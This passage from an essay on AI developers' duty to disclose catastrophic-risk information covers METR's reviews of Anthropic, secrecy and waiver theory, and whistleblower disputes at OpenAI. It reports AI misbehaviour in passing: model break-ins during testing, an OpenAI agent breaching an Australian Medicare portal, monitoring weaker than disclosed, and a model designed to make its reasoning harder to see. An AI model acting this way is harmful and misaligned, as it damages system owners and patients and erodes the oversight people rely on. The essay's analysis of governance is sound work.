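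METR's October 2026 review provides a test of these arguments. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, though mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competent citizen who had read only the public version would therefore have thought the safeguards were better than they were.

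Confidential access helped here because the reviewers could tell the public which way the missing evidence pointed without revealing it. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. On the equal-standing version, even an unused veto is objectionable, since the public received the warning only because Anthropic allowed it.

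In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a disagreement like this, too, citizens need to see enough of the evidence to decide whom to believe.

A British parliamentary committee has since asked for more. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 about the redactions in METR's assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". On the same day Byrne (2026), under the same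 title, asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

Byrne's second request removes much of Anthropic's reason for refusing, because competitors cannot learn from a document that the committee keeps secret unless somebody leaks it. Members of Parliament, unlike METR, answer to voters, so telling them goes further towards meeting the authorisation version. But they would have less technical skill than METR, and they could not show their constituents the evidence behind any law they proposed.

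Legislators may also need outsiders to correct what a company tells them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, had caused break-ins by its models. The company later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. If nobody outside Congress had known of the letter, critics could not have challenged it.

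The Medicare breach shows another weakness of leaving disclosure to private channels. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The people running the portal needed to know at once so they could secure it. Patients would have had an individual claim to be told if the agent had exposed their records. On the political ground, Australians in general had a claim to be told even if it exposed no records, because their government has to decide how far AI agents may operate on public networks. A confidential report to an American regulator would have met none of these claims unless the regulator passed it on.

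Publishing everything immediately would also have been a mistake, because other attackers might have used the same weakness. The developer could have told the government privately first, and the public once the weakness was fixed. A developer can thus reasonably tell only a regulator about dangerous details, and about an incident in its first days. But the public must also receive the risk estimate and the developer's safety record, because voters need them to judge both the developer and the regulator.

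### Notice before exposure and notice before legislation

On the individual ground, notice must come before exposure, just as a surgeon must explain the risks before an operation for the patient's consent to count. Exposure to a model can begin before its release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which went on sale the next month. Announcing a danger at launch would be too late for people whom a model can harm during testing.

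On the political ground, notice has to come early enough for a legislature to act, which may take years. California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act give some idea of how long. For comparison, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026.

| Law | Starting point | Point reached | Time taken | Model releases at that pace |
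|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months | About 5 |
| EU AI Act | Proposed, April 2021 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 51 months | About 21 |
| EU AI Act | Proposed, April 2021 | Commission can enforce those duties, August 2026 | 63 months | About 26 |

The Californian figure makes the legislature look faster than it was, because SB 53 drew on an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The European process was slow partly because lawmakers first misunderstood the technology. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. Legislators had to add rules for them later.

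A test report on a finished model reaches lawmakers too late to affect that model. Lawmakers need to know what developers expect from models several releases ahead, and how fast those expectations are changing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. At that pace, if a legislature takes a year to pass a law, as much progress happens in that time as would previously have taken two years.

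To calculate the cost of delay in the invented country, suppose that the 2% risk is spread evenly over two years, that passing the law and bringing it into force takes one year, and that the law still costs $2,000 per resident. Each month the law is in force then saves each resident about $417 in expectation.

| Developer discloses its estimate | Months the law operates | Net gain per resident |
|---|---|---|
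| At once | 12 | $3,000 |
| After 3 months | 9 | $1,750 |
| After 6 months | 6 | $500 |
| After 9 months | 3 | −$750 |

Once a developer has withheld its estimate for about seven months, the law is no longer worth passing. If it publishes in the ninth month, residents still learn of the estimate before most of the remaining danger, but their legislature learns of it too late for this law to be useful.

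A duty to disclose promptly also achieves little unless developers look for problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. An outside review prompted the discovery of the January break-in, which Anthropic missed until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened its search to some 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

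### Early warnings and false alarms

Early warnings are wrong more often than later ones, so astronomers have agreed in advance when to issue them. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notification when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It recommends that governments start to prepare only when an object wider than about 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of striking within 20 years.

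The network applied its notification threshold to asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile detected on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. The network issued its notification on 29 January 2025, after the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. The probability reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

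The probability rose and fell because new observations refined the asteroid's predicted path, not because the astronomers had made a mistake. At first they knew only that the asteroid would pass somewhere within a wide band that included the Earth. As observations narrowed the band, the Earth took up a larger share of it, so the probability rose. It fell once the band no longer included the Earth. If the calculations are sound, about 99 out of every 100 objects that only just reach the 1% threshold will miss. The network accepts this rate of false alarms in return for years of warning when an object is on course to hit.

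The warning also encouraged observatories around the world to keep tracking the asteroid, and after their measurements the forecast no longer showed a danger. Anyone interested could find 2024 YR4 on NASA's public list of possible impacts before the notification. The threshold determined only when the network alerted everyone else.

A developer could follow the same practice by publishing its estimates regularly and announcing them more prominently once they passed an agreed level. The 2% estimate in the invented country would already exceed the astronomers' threshold. But estimates of AI risk rest largely on judgement, whereas an asteroid's orbit follows well-understood physics and independent observers can check it. Estimates of AI risk may also never be resolved. Everyone can see when an asteroid misses, but a year without a catastrophe does not show that a 2% estimate was too high.

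The cost of false alarms depends heavily on how the legislature responds. Suppose the developer sees an early sign that the risk is 2%, though it may turn out to be only 0.1%. Alarm costs each resident $400 whether or not the sign is right. If the sign is right, the law leaves each resident $8,000 better off, before counting the cost of alarm. If it is wrong, each resident pays $2,000 for a law that saves them $500, a net loss of $1,500. Publication breaks even when the sign has a 20% chance of being right, since 0.2 × $8,000 − 0.8 × $1,500 = $400.

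The legislature could do better by passing a law that takes effect only if further tests confirm the sign. If the tests came back in time, a false alarm would then cost only the $400, and publication would be worthwhile above a 5% chance. This is another reason to publish the uncertainty with the estimate, since lawmakers who see only the 2% have no reason to make the law conditional.

### What the current rules require

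SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

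New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers and publish annual reports.

The EU relies more on confidential reporting. Saeri and colleagues describe the AI Act's disclosure duties as technical documents for regulators and notices to people using AI systems. Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, they send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of the riskiest models and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce risks to society as a whole.

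| Provision | Who receives the information | Ground it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | The public | Political, on all three versions |
| SB 53: summary of risks with each new model | The public | Political, though it comes too late to legislate about that model |
| SB 53: risks from internal use | A state office, exempt from public records law | Political, on the instrumental version only |
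| SB 53: alert within 24 hours | An authority able to respond | The safety of particular people, as with the skater on thin ice |
| SB 53: description of each redaction and the reason for it | The public | Political, on the authorisation and equal-standing versions |
| RAISE Act: incidents within 72 hours | A state office | Political, on the instrumental version |
| EU code: full model report | The AI Office | Political, on the instrumental version |
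| EU code: published summaries | The public, where needed to deal with the risk | Political, on the instrumental version |

The rule on redactions comes closest to the idea that citizens are entitled to judge for themselves. A company may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR similarly insisted on the right to disclose that material had been redacted from its assessment of Anthropic, so readers could tell how much they were missing.

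SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company, while Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Citizens can read the framework and argue about it, but they cannot see the reports on internal use, even though the break-ins of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing.

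SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a model's misbehaviour counts mainly when the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. Neither the Medicare breach nor the January break-in is likely to meet that definition. Individuals can do little with information about a near miss that hurts nobody, but it is among the best evidence a legislature can get before a disaster.

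British legislators have been considering a broader definition that would cover events in which no one is injured. After the Hugging Face break-in, the chair of the science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). According to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), Byrne's Business Committee planned to ask developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, evaded safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control may be failing.

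None of the American or European rules requires a developer to publish its leaders' own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which enforces the duty not to mislead. If the invented country had the same law, the developer, whose own estimate is 2%, could not claim that the risk was 0.1%. But it could still publish its framework and test summaries on time without ever mentioning the 2% estimate.

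## Can the duty be waived, and by whom?

Some residents of the invented country would rather not hear the developer's estimate, because it would frighten them and they could do little to protect themselves. A developer that wanted to stay silent might argue that these residents have released it from its duty to disclose, as a patient releases her doctor by asking not to hear her prognosis.

### The right not to know

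Several international texts recognise a right not to know about one's own health. The European Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine entitles people to any information collected about their health, but also protects the wishes of those who do not want it. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome lets each person decide whether to learn the results of a genetic test. The World Medical Association lets patients refuse information by explicit request, unless someone else's life depends on their having it.

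*Incidental findings of uncertain significance* (Hofmann 2016) reviews the arguments about a patient's right not to know. Supporters of this right appeal mainly to autonomy. A patient who chooses what to hear controls her own life, and a doctor who insists on telling her takes some of that control away. If no treatment exists, the news gives her no new options, so she loses little by refusing it. She may also avoid needless fear. For example, someone who learns of a vague genetic weakness might give up hiking for no good reason.

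Opponents reply that the news could save the patient's life, and that relatives who share her genes may need it too. Some agree with Kant that preferring ignorance is irrational. In practice, too, a doctor can hardly ask a patient whether she wants to hear about a finding without revealing that there is one.

Hofmann thinks most of these arguments, on both sides, fail when nobody knows what a finding means. He discusses Jennifer, a healthy woman of 39 who had a test for two breast cancer genes and agreed to have 20 other genes checked. She had a mutation linked to stomach cancer. Doctors often advise carriers with a family history of the disease to have their stomachs removed, but Jennifer's family had no such history, and no one could tell her what the result meant for her. Hofmann concludes that people may remain ignorant of results like this if they wish.

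For a resident thinking only of her own life, the developer's estimate is like Jennifer's result, because it is uncertain and the resident can do almost nothing about it. On the individual ground, she may therefore decline to hear it. But a laboratory can withhold Jennifer's result without affecting anyone else's access to their own. The developer has one estimate for the whole country, so the only sure way to keep it from this resident is to keep it from everyone.

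### One citizen's indifference

Suppose that 60 million of the 200 million residents would rather not know. If the developer stays silent for their sake, it deprives the other 140 million of information they want and have a claim to. If it publishes, the 60 million can choose not to read the report, although headlines will still reach many of them. Even if the alarm cost each of them $400, the total would be $24 billion, far less than the $1.6 trillion the safety law is worth.

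Courts have faced a similar conflict over public trials. In 1978, the lawyer for a man facing a murder trial in Virginia asked the judge to clear the courtroom. The prosecutor did not object, and the judge agreed. In *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge was wrong to do so because the public has its own right to attend criminal trials. An open trial also protects the defendant, but he cannot waive the public's right by giving up his own protection.

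A citizen's claim to hazard information likewise rests on what citizens are entitled to do together, so her indifference does not release the developer from what it owes the others. It does not permanently end her own claim either. She may ignore this year's risk report and want to read the next one, just as someone who skips one election can still vote in the next.

She is free not to read the evidence, but she has a weaker case for voting without reading it. The World Medical Association's exception applies to patients whose ignorance endangers other people, and a vote against the safety law costs her fellow residents $160,000 in expectation if the developer is right. They can fairly criticise her for voting that way after refusing to look at the evidence. She could abstain, which would respect both their interests and her wish not to know.

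### Secrecy by public decision

A waiver is an act, and a body of citizens acts through its procedures. Its legislature could waive part of the duty by passing a law that allows developers to keep some hazard information secret. A poll in which 70% of residents said they would rather not know would not release a developer, and neither would hardly anyone downloading its last report.

On the instrumental version of the political ground, a law permitting secrecy would matter only through its effects. If disclosure would do more good than secrecy, the residents' vote for the law would not change that. On the authorisation version, the vote matters more, because people who can permit a risky project can presumably also permit some secrecy about it. The equal-standing version is harder to satisfy, because a majority cannot consent on the minority's behalf to the developer treating the minority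 as inferiors. The secrecy must therefore leave all the residents with some control over the developer.

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson explained how secrecy and democratic control might be compatible. Citizens can hold a government to account only if they know what it is doing, yet some policies that they want would fail if everyone knew the details. Police in unmarked cars would catch few speeding drivers if the drivers knew the cars' number plates. Thompson's solution is second-order publicity, in which the government discloses that something is secret and why, but not the secret itself. A town can debate whether to use unmarked cars, vote for them and change its mind later without anyone publishing the plates. Officials must actually defend the secrecy in public, not just have a defence available if someone asks.

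This approach suits information such as the weak points in a developer's monitoring. Legislators can debate whether companies should publish these weak points, hear from critics and decide against publication without describing any of the weaknesses.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Second-order publicity is impossible when citizens do not know that a secret exists. Thompson and Amy Gutmann call such a secret deep. They call a secret shallow when citizens know that officials are withholding something but not what it is.

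The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The developer's 2% estimate could be a very deep secret even if fifty managers knew it, provided they all owned shares in the company and so had little reason to object. If the fifty included a judge, an opposition politician and an outside scientist, someone would be more likely to challenge the secrecy.

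The OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal was a deep secret from the Australian government for about three months, because officials did not know there was anything to ask about. The evidence redacted from METR's assessment of Anthropic was a shallow secret, because readers knew it was missing and a British parliamentary committee could ask for it.

Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* defends official secrecy more strongly than Thompson does. She holds that citizens can authorise policies without knowing their details, and therefore concludes that once they have authorised a government to classify information, they are obliged not to seek it out or disclose it.

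One objection is that a command cannot guide people who have never heard of it. Mokrosinska replies that many secret policies are not meant to guide the public. A foreign intelligence programme is meant to guide agents, and it can do so while everyone else is unaware of it. However, the rule that keeps outsiders away from the programme is addressed to them. If the government hides the programme's existence, it cannot tell citizens to leave the information alone, so on this objection the restriction has no authority over them. Mokrosinska thus arrives at a distinction much like Thompson's, though by asking what makes a command binding.

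A private developer can draw little support from her argument. Developers have no general right to command the public, so marking a risk report "confidential" does not give citizens a duty to stop asking about it. A legislature could impose that duty, but only through a law that citizens know about.

She also has to explain how citizens can check that officials are staying within their limits when the details are secret. One mechanism she considers is retrospective disclosure, in which the government opens its files later and citizens judge it then. This can work for a trade negotiation or a near miss in a laboratory. It would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody alive to judge, and it would come too late to prevent a lesser one.

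### Four conditions for a collective waiver

These arguments suggest that a waiver by citizens as a body should meet four conditions. The decision must be public. Voters must know in general terms what they are giving up. The waiver must have an end date, and voters must be able to revoke it before then.

Requiring publicity rules out a minister's private promise to the developer that its estimate will stay secret. But it can cause trouble when announcing that a secret exists reveals part of it. If a developer announced that it was withholding a test of one model's ability to evade a particular monitor, an attacker would learn where to look. A law covering monitoring weaknesses at every company would reveal much less, because it would apply whether or not any given company had found one.

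An end date on a waiver helps only if it leaves enough time to legislate. In the earlier example of delay, the safety law was no longer worth passing once the developer had withheld its estimate for about seven months, so a one-year waiver would expire too late.

A waiver's end date matters for information that voters would use, such as how many nuclear weapons their country has and how safely it stores them. The United States has kept weapon design information secret since the 1940s with no fixed date for releasing it, and few Americans object. This isn't a counterexample, because citizens never had a claim to instructions for building a bomb and so had nothing to waive.

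Revocation protects voters who change their minds and young people who could not vote when the waiver passed. But it would be unfair to a developer that gave secrets to a regulator in return for a promise of confidentiality if the next legislature published them all. Legislators could avoid most of this unfairness by applying the change only to new information, or by giving notice.

Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, since a legislature can release a withheld report later but cannot recall one that competitors have read. Voters who are unsure therefore have some reason to allow a short period of secrecy first, provided the developer keeps the records and the delay leaves them enough time to pass a law.

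Even a waiver that met all four conditions would bind only the people whose legislature passed it. If Barbadians have a claim to know what risk a Californian company is imposing on them, the California legislature cannot waive that claim for them.

### How can people waive what they do not know?

The condition that voters be informed leads to a regress. To decide whether to give up a piece of information, they need to know how much it matters, and they may need the information itself to find that out.

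Suppose secrecy would benefit each resident of the invented country by $100, because the developer could work faster without helping its rivals. The residents don't know the developer's private estimate, but for simplicity, suppose it is either 0.1%, as they believe, or 2%. Hearing 0.1% would change nothing, while hearing 2% would lead them to pass the law, for a gain of $8,000 each. The expected cost of not hearing the estimate is therefore, for each resident, $8,000 multiplied by the chance that it is 2%. Averaging over the two possible estimates is appropriate because people deciding on a waiver don't yet know which one they would hear.

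| Chance that the private estimate is 2% | Expected cost of not hearing it | Net effect of the waiver per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80 | +$20 |
| 5% | $400 | −$300 |
| 10% | $800 | −$700 |
| 100% (as the developer knows) | $8,000 | −$7,900 |

The waiver is worthwhile only if the chance of bad news is below 1.25%. Residents have no good way to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. The developer knows the actual chance and benefits if residents guess too low.

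Patients escape this regress because they can learn how serious a subject is before declining the details. A surgeon can say that an operation is sometimes fatal and ask whether the patient wants to hear more. A patient who said no believing that the worst outcome was a headache would not have waived anything.

An independent reviewer could give voters a similar preview, as METR did when it warned that the evidence missing from Anthropic's public risk report made the company's monitoring look weaker. Voters who hear such a warning know they are giving up something important. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because they still have to trust the reviewer.

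A legislature could also limit the waiver by letting developers keep their estimates secret only while those estimates stay below 0.4%, the level at which the safety law becomes worth passing. If residents had reason to believe a developer was obeying the rule, they could infer from its silence that its estimate was below 0.4%, so the developer would in effect have disclosed the most important fact about its estimate. Voters can waive disclosure of the details once they know roughly how large the danger is, but they cannot validly waive that rough knowledge in advance, because without it they don't know what they are agreeing to.

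### A core that citizens cannot waive

International human rights documents go further, holding that a people cannot waive its right to some knowledge. In 2005 the legal scholar Diane Orentlicher updated UN principles on combating impunity, the failure to hold anyone accountable for grave human rights abuses. Under the second principle, every people has "the inalienable right to know the truth about past events" in which heinous crimes were committed, and about the circumstances and reasons that led to them.

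The right should be inalienable because, after a dictatorship falls, the army may still be strong enough to demand silence in return for peace, and a new government may be tempted to agree. The principles also treat knowledge of the truth as a safeguard against the abuses happening again. Much like the political ground for disclosing AI risk, that reason concerns what a people can do together in the future. A legislature facing a rich industry might also bargain away information that its citizens will later need.

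But the analogy fails in several ways. An estimate that catastrophe has a 2% chance may never be proved right or wrong, unlike a claim that a massacre happened. A developer that takes a risk with other people's lives may have acted badly without committing any crime, let alone a heinous one. Secrecy about past atrocities mostly protects the perpetrators, while some secrecy about AI protects possible victims, for example by keeping the details of a biological weapon from someone who would build it. The principles are also addressed to states and are not a treaty.

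The analogy works better for facts about the past, such as a developer's test logs, the warnings its staff gave and the risk estimate it believed at the time. If an AI disaster left survivors, they would have a claim to these records close to the one the principles describe. Under the principles, states should preserve archives of abuses. For the same reason, a developer could reasonably be required to preserve its safety records, even during a valid waiver.

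A better argument that a core of the duty cannot be waived comes from the idea of waiver itself. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. An electorate that permanently gave up all knowledge of AI risk would do something similar on a smaller scale. It would use its power of self-government to give up control over one of the greatest dangers it faces, and would never learn of a reason to take that control back.

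On this argument, citizens cannot waive the duty to tell them that a developer is withholding something, why it is doing so, and roughly how large the danger is, because they need those facts to revoke any other waiver. The duty holds even if nearly everyone sincerely wants to remain ignorant. That may seem paternalistic, but nobody has to read a published figure, and a majority that prefers not to look has no good reason to stop the minority, or next year's voters, from looking.

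### Confidentiality agreements with staff

AI companies require their staff to sign confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement can bind the company and the engineer who signs it, but it doesn't change the company's duty to the public, because citizens are not parties to it and have not released the company from that duty. In practice, though, these agreements can keep a secret deep, meaning that the public doesn't know it exists, because staff are often the only people who could reveal its existence.

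Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He was one of 13 people who signed the June 2024 warning letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. The following month, a press report revealed that whistleblowers had complained that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, as *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes. If Kokotajlo had signed, he would have kept his shares, but the public would have lost a witness and received nothing in return.

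A promise of confidentiality gives employees a real reason to keep quiet about a product design, a colleague's salary or a security flaw. It has much less force when the company uses it to hide information it owes the public, because nobody can gain a right to conceal such information by paying others to help.

The law protects only some of the staff who speak out. Sayidali and colleagues note that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, while the dangers that worry AI staff are often legal. California's SB 53 goes further and protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers who qualify. SB 53 also does not list journalists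 or outside research groups among the protected recipients.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*,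 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The inquiry reportedly began after a September press article about Astra, a model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see.

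The researchers deny wrongdoing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they were not the source of the article and that it had undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them out.

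Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, the researchers have an interest in clearing their names, and METR declined to comment. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information, and set a 13 November deadline for answers.

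Even if OpenAI's suspicions were correct, they would justify less secrecy than the company might want. Voters need to know whether a new model's design makes it harder to monitor, since they might want a law against building systems that people cannot oversee, but they do not need the design itself. OpenAI may be entitled to punish an employee who leaks the design, but no agreement with its staff can waive its duty to tell the public whether the model is harder to monitor.

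If the researchers are right, the harm goes beyond three lost jobs. They say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and that staff can no longer tell which contacts with outsiders are allowed. Employees who fear being fired for a conversation that was normal last month will avoid permitted conversations too. Fewer outsiders then learn that there is anything to ask about, which on Pozen's account makes the company's secrets deeper.

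The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the company published those rules, citizens would know which subjects its staff may not discuss, and could press for a law overriding any restriction they found unacceptable.
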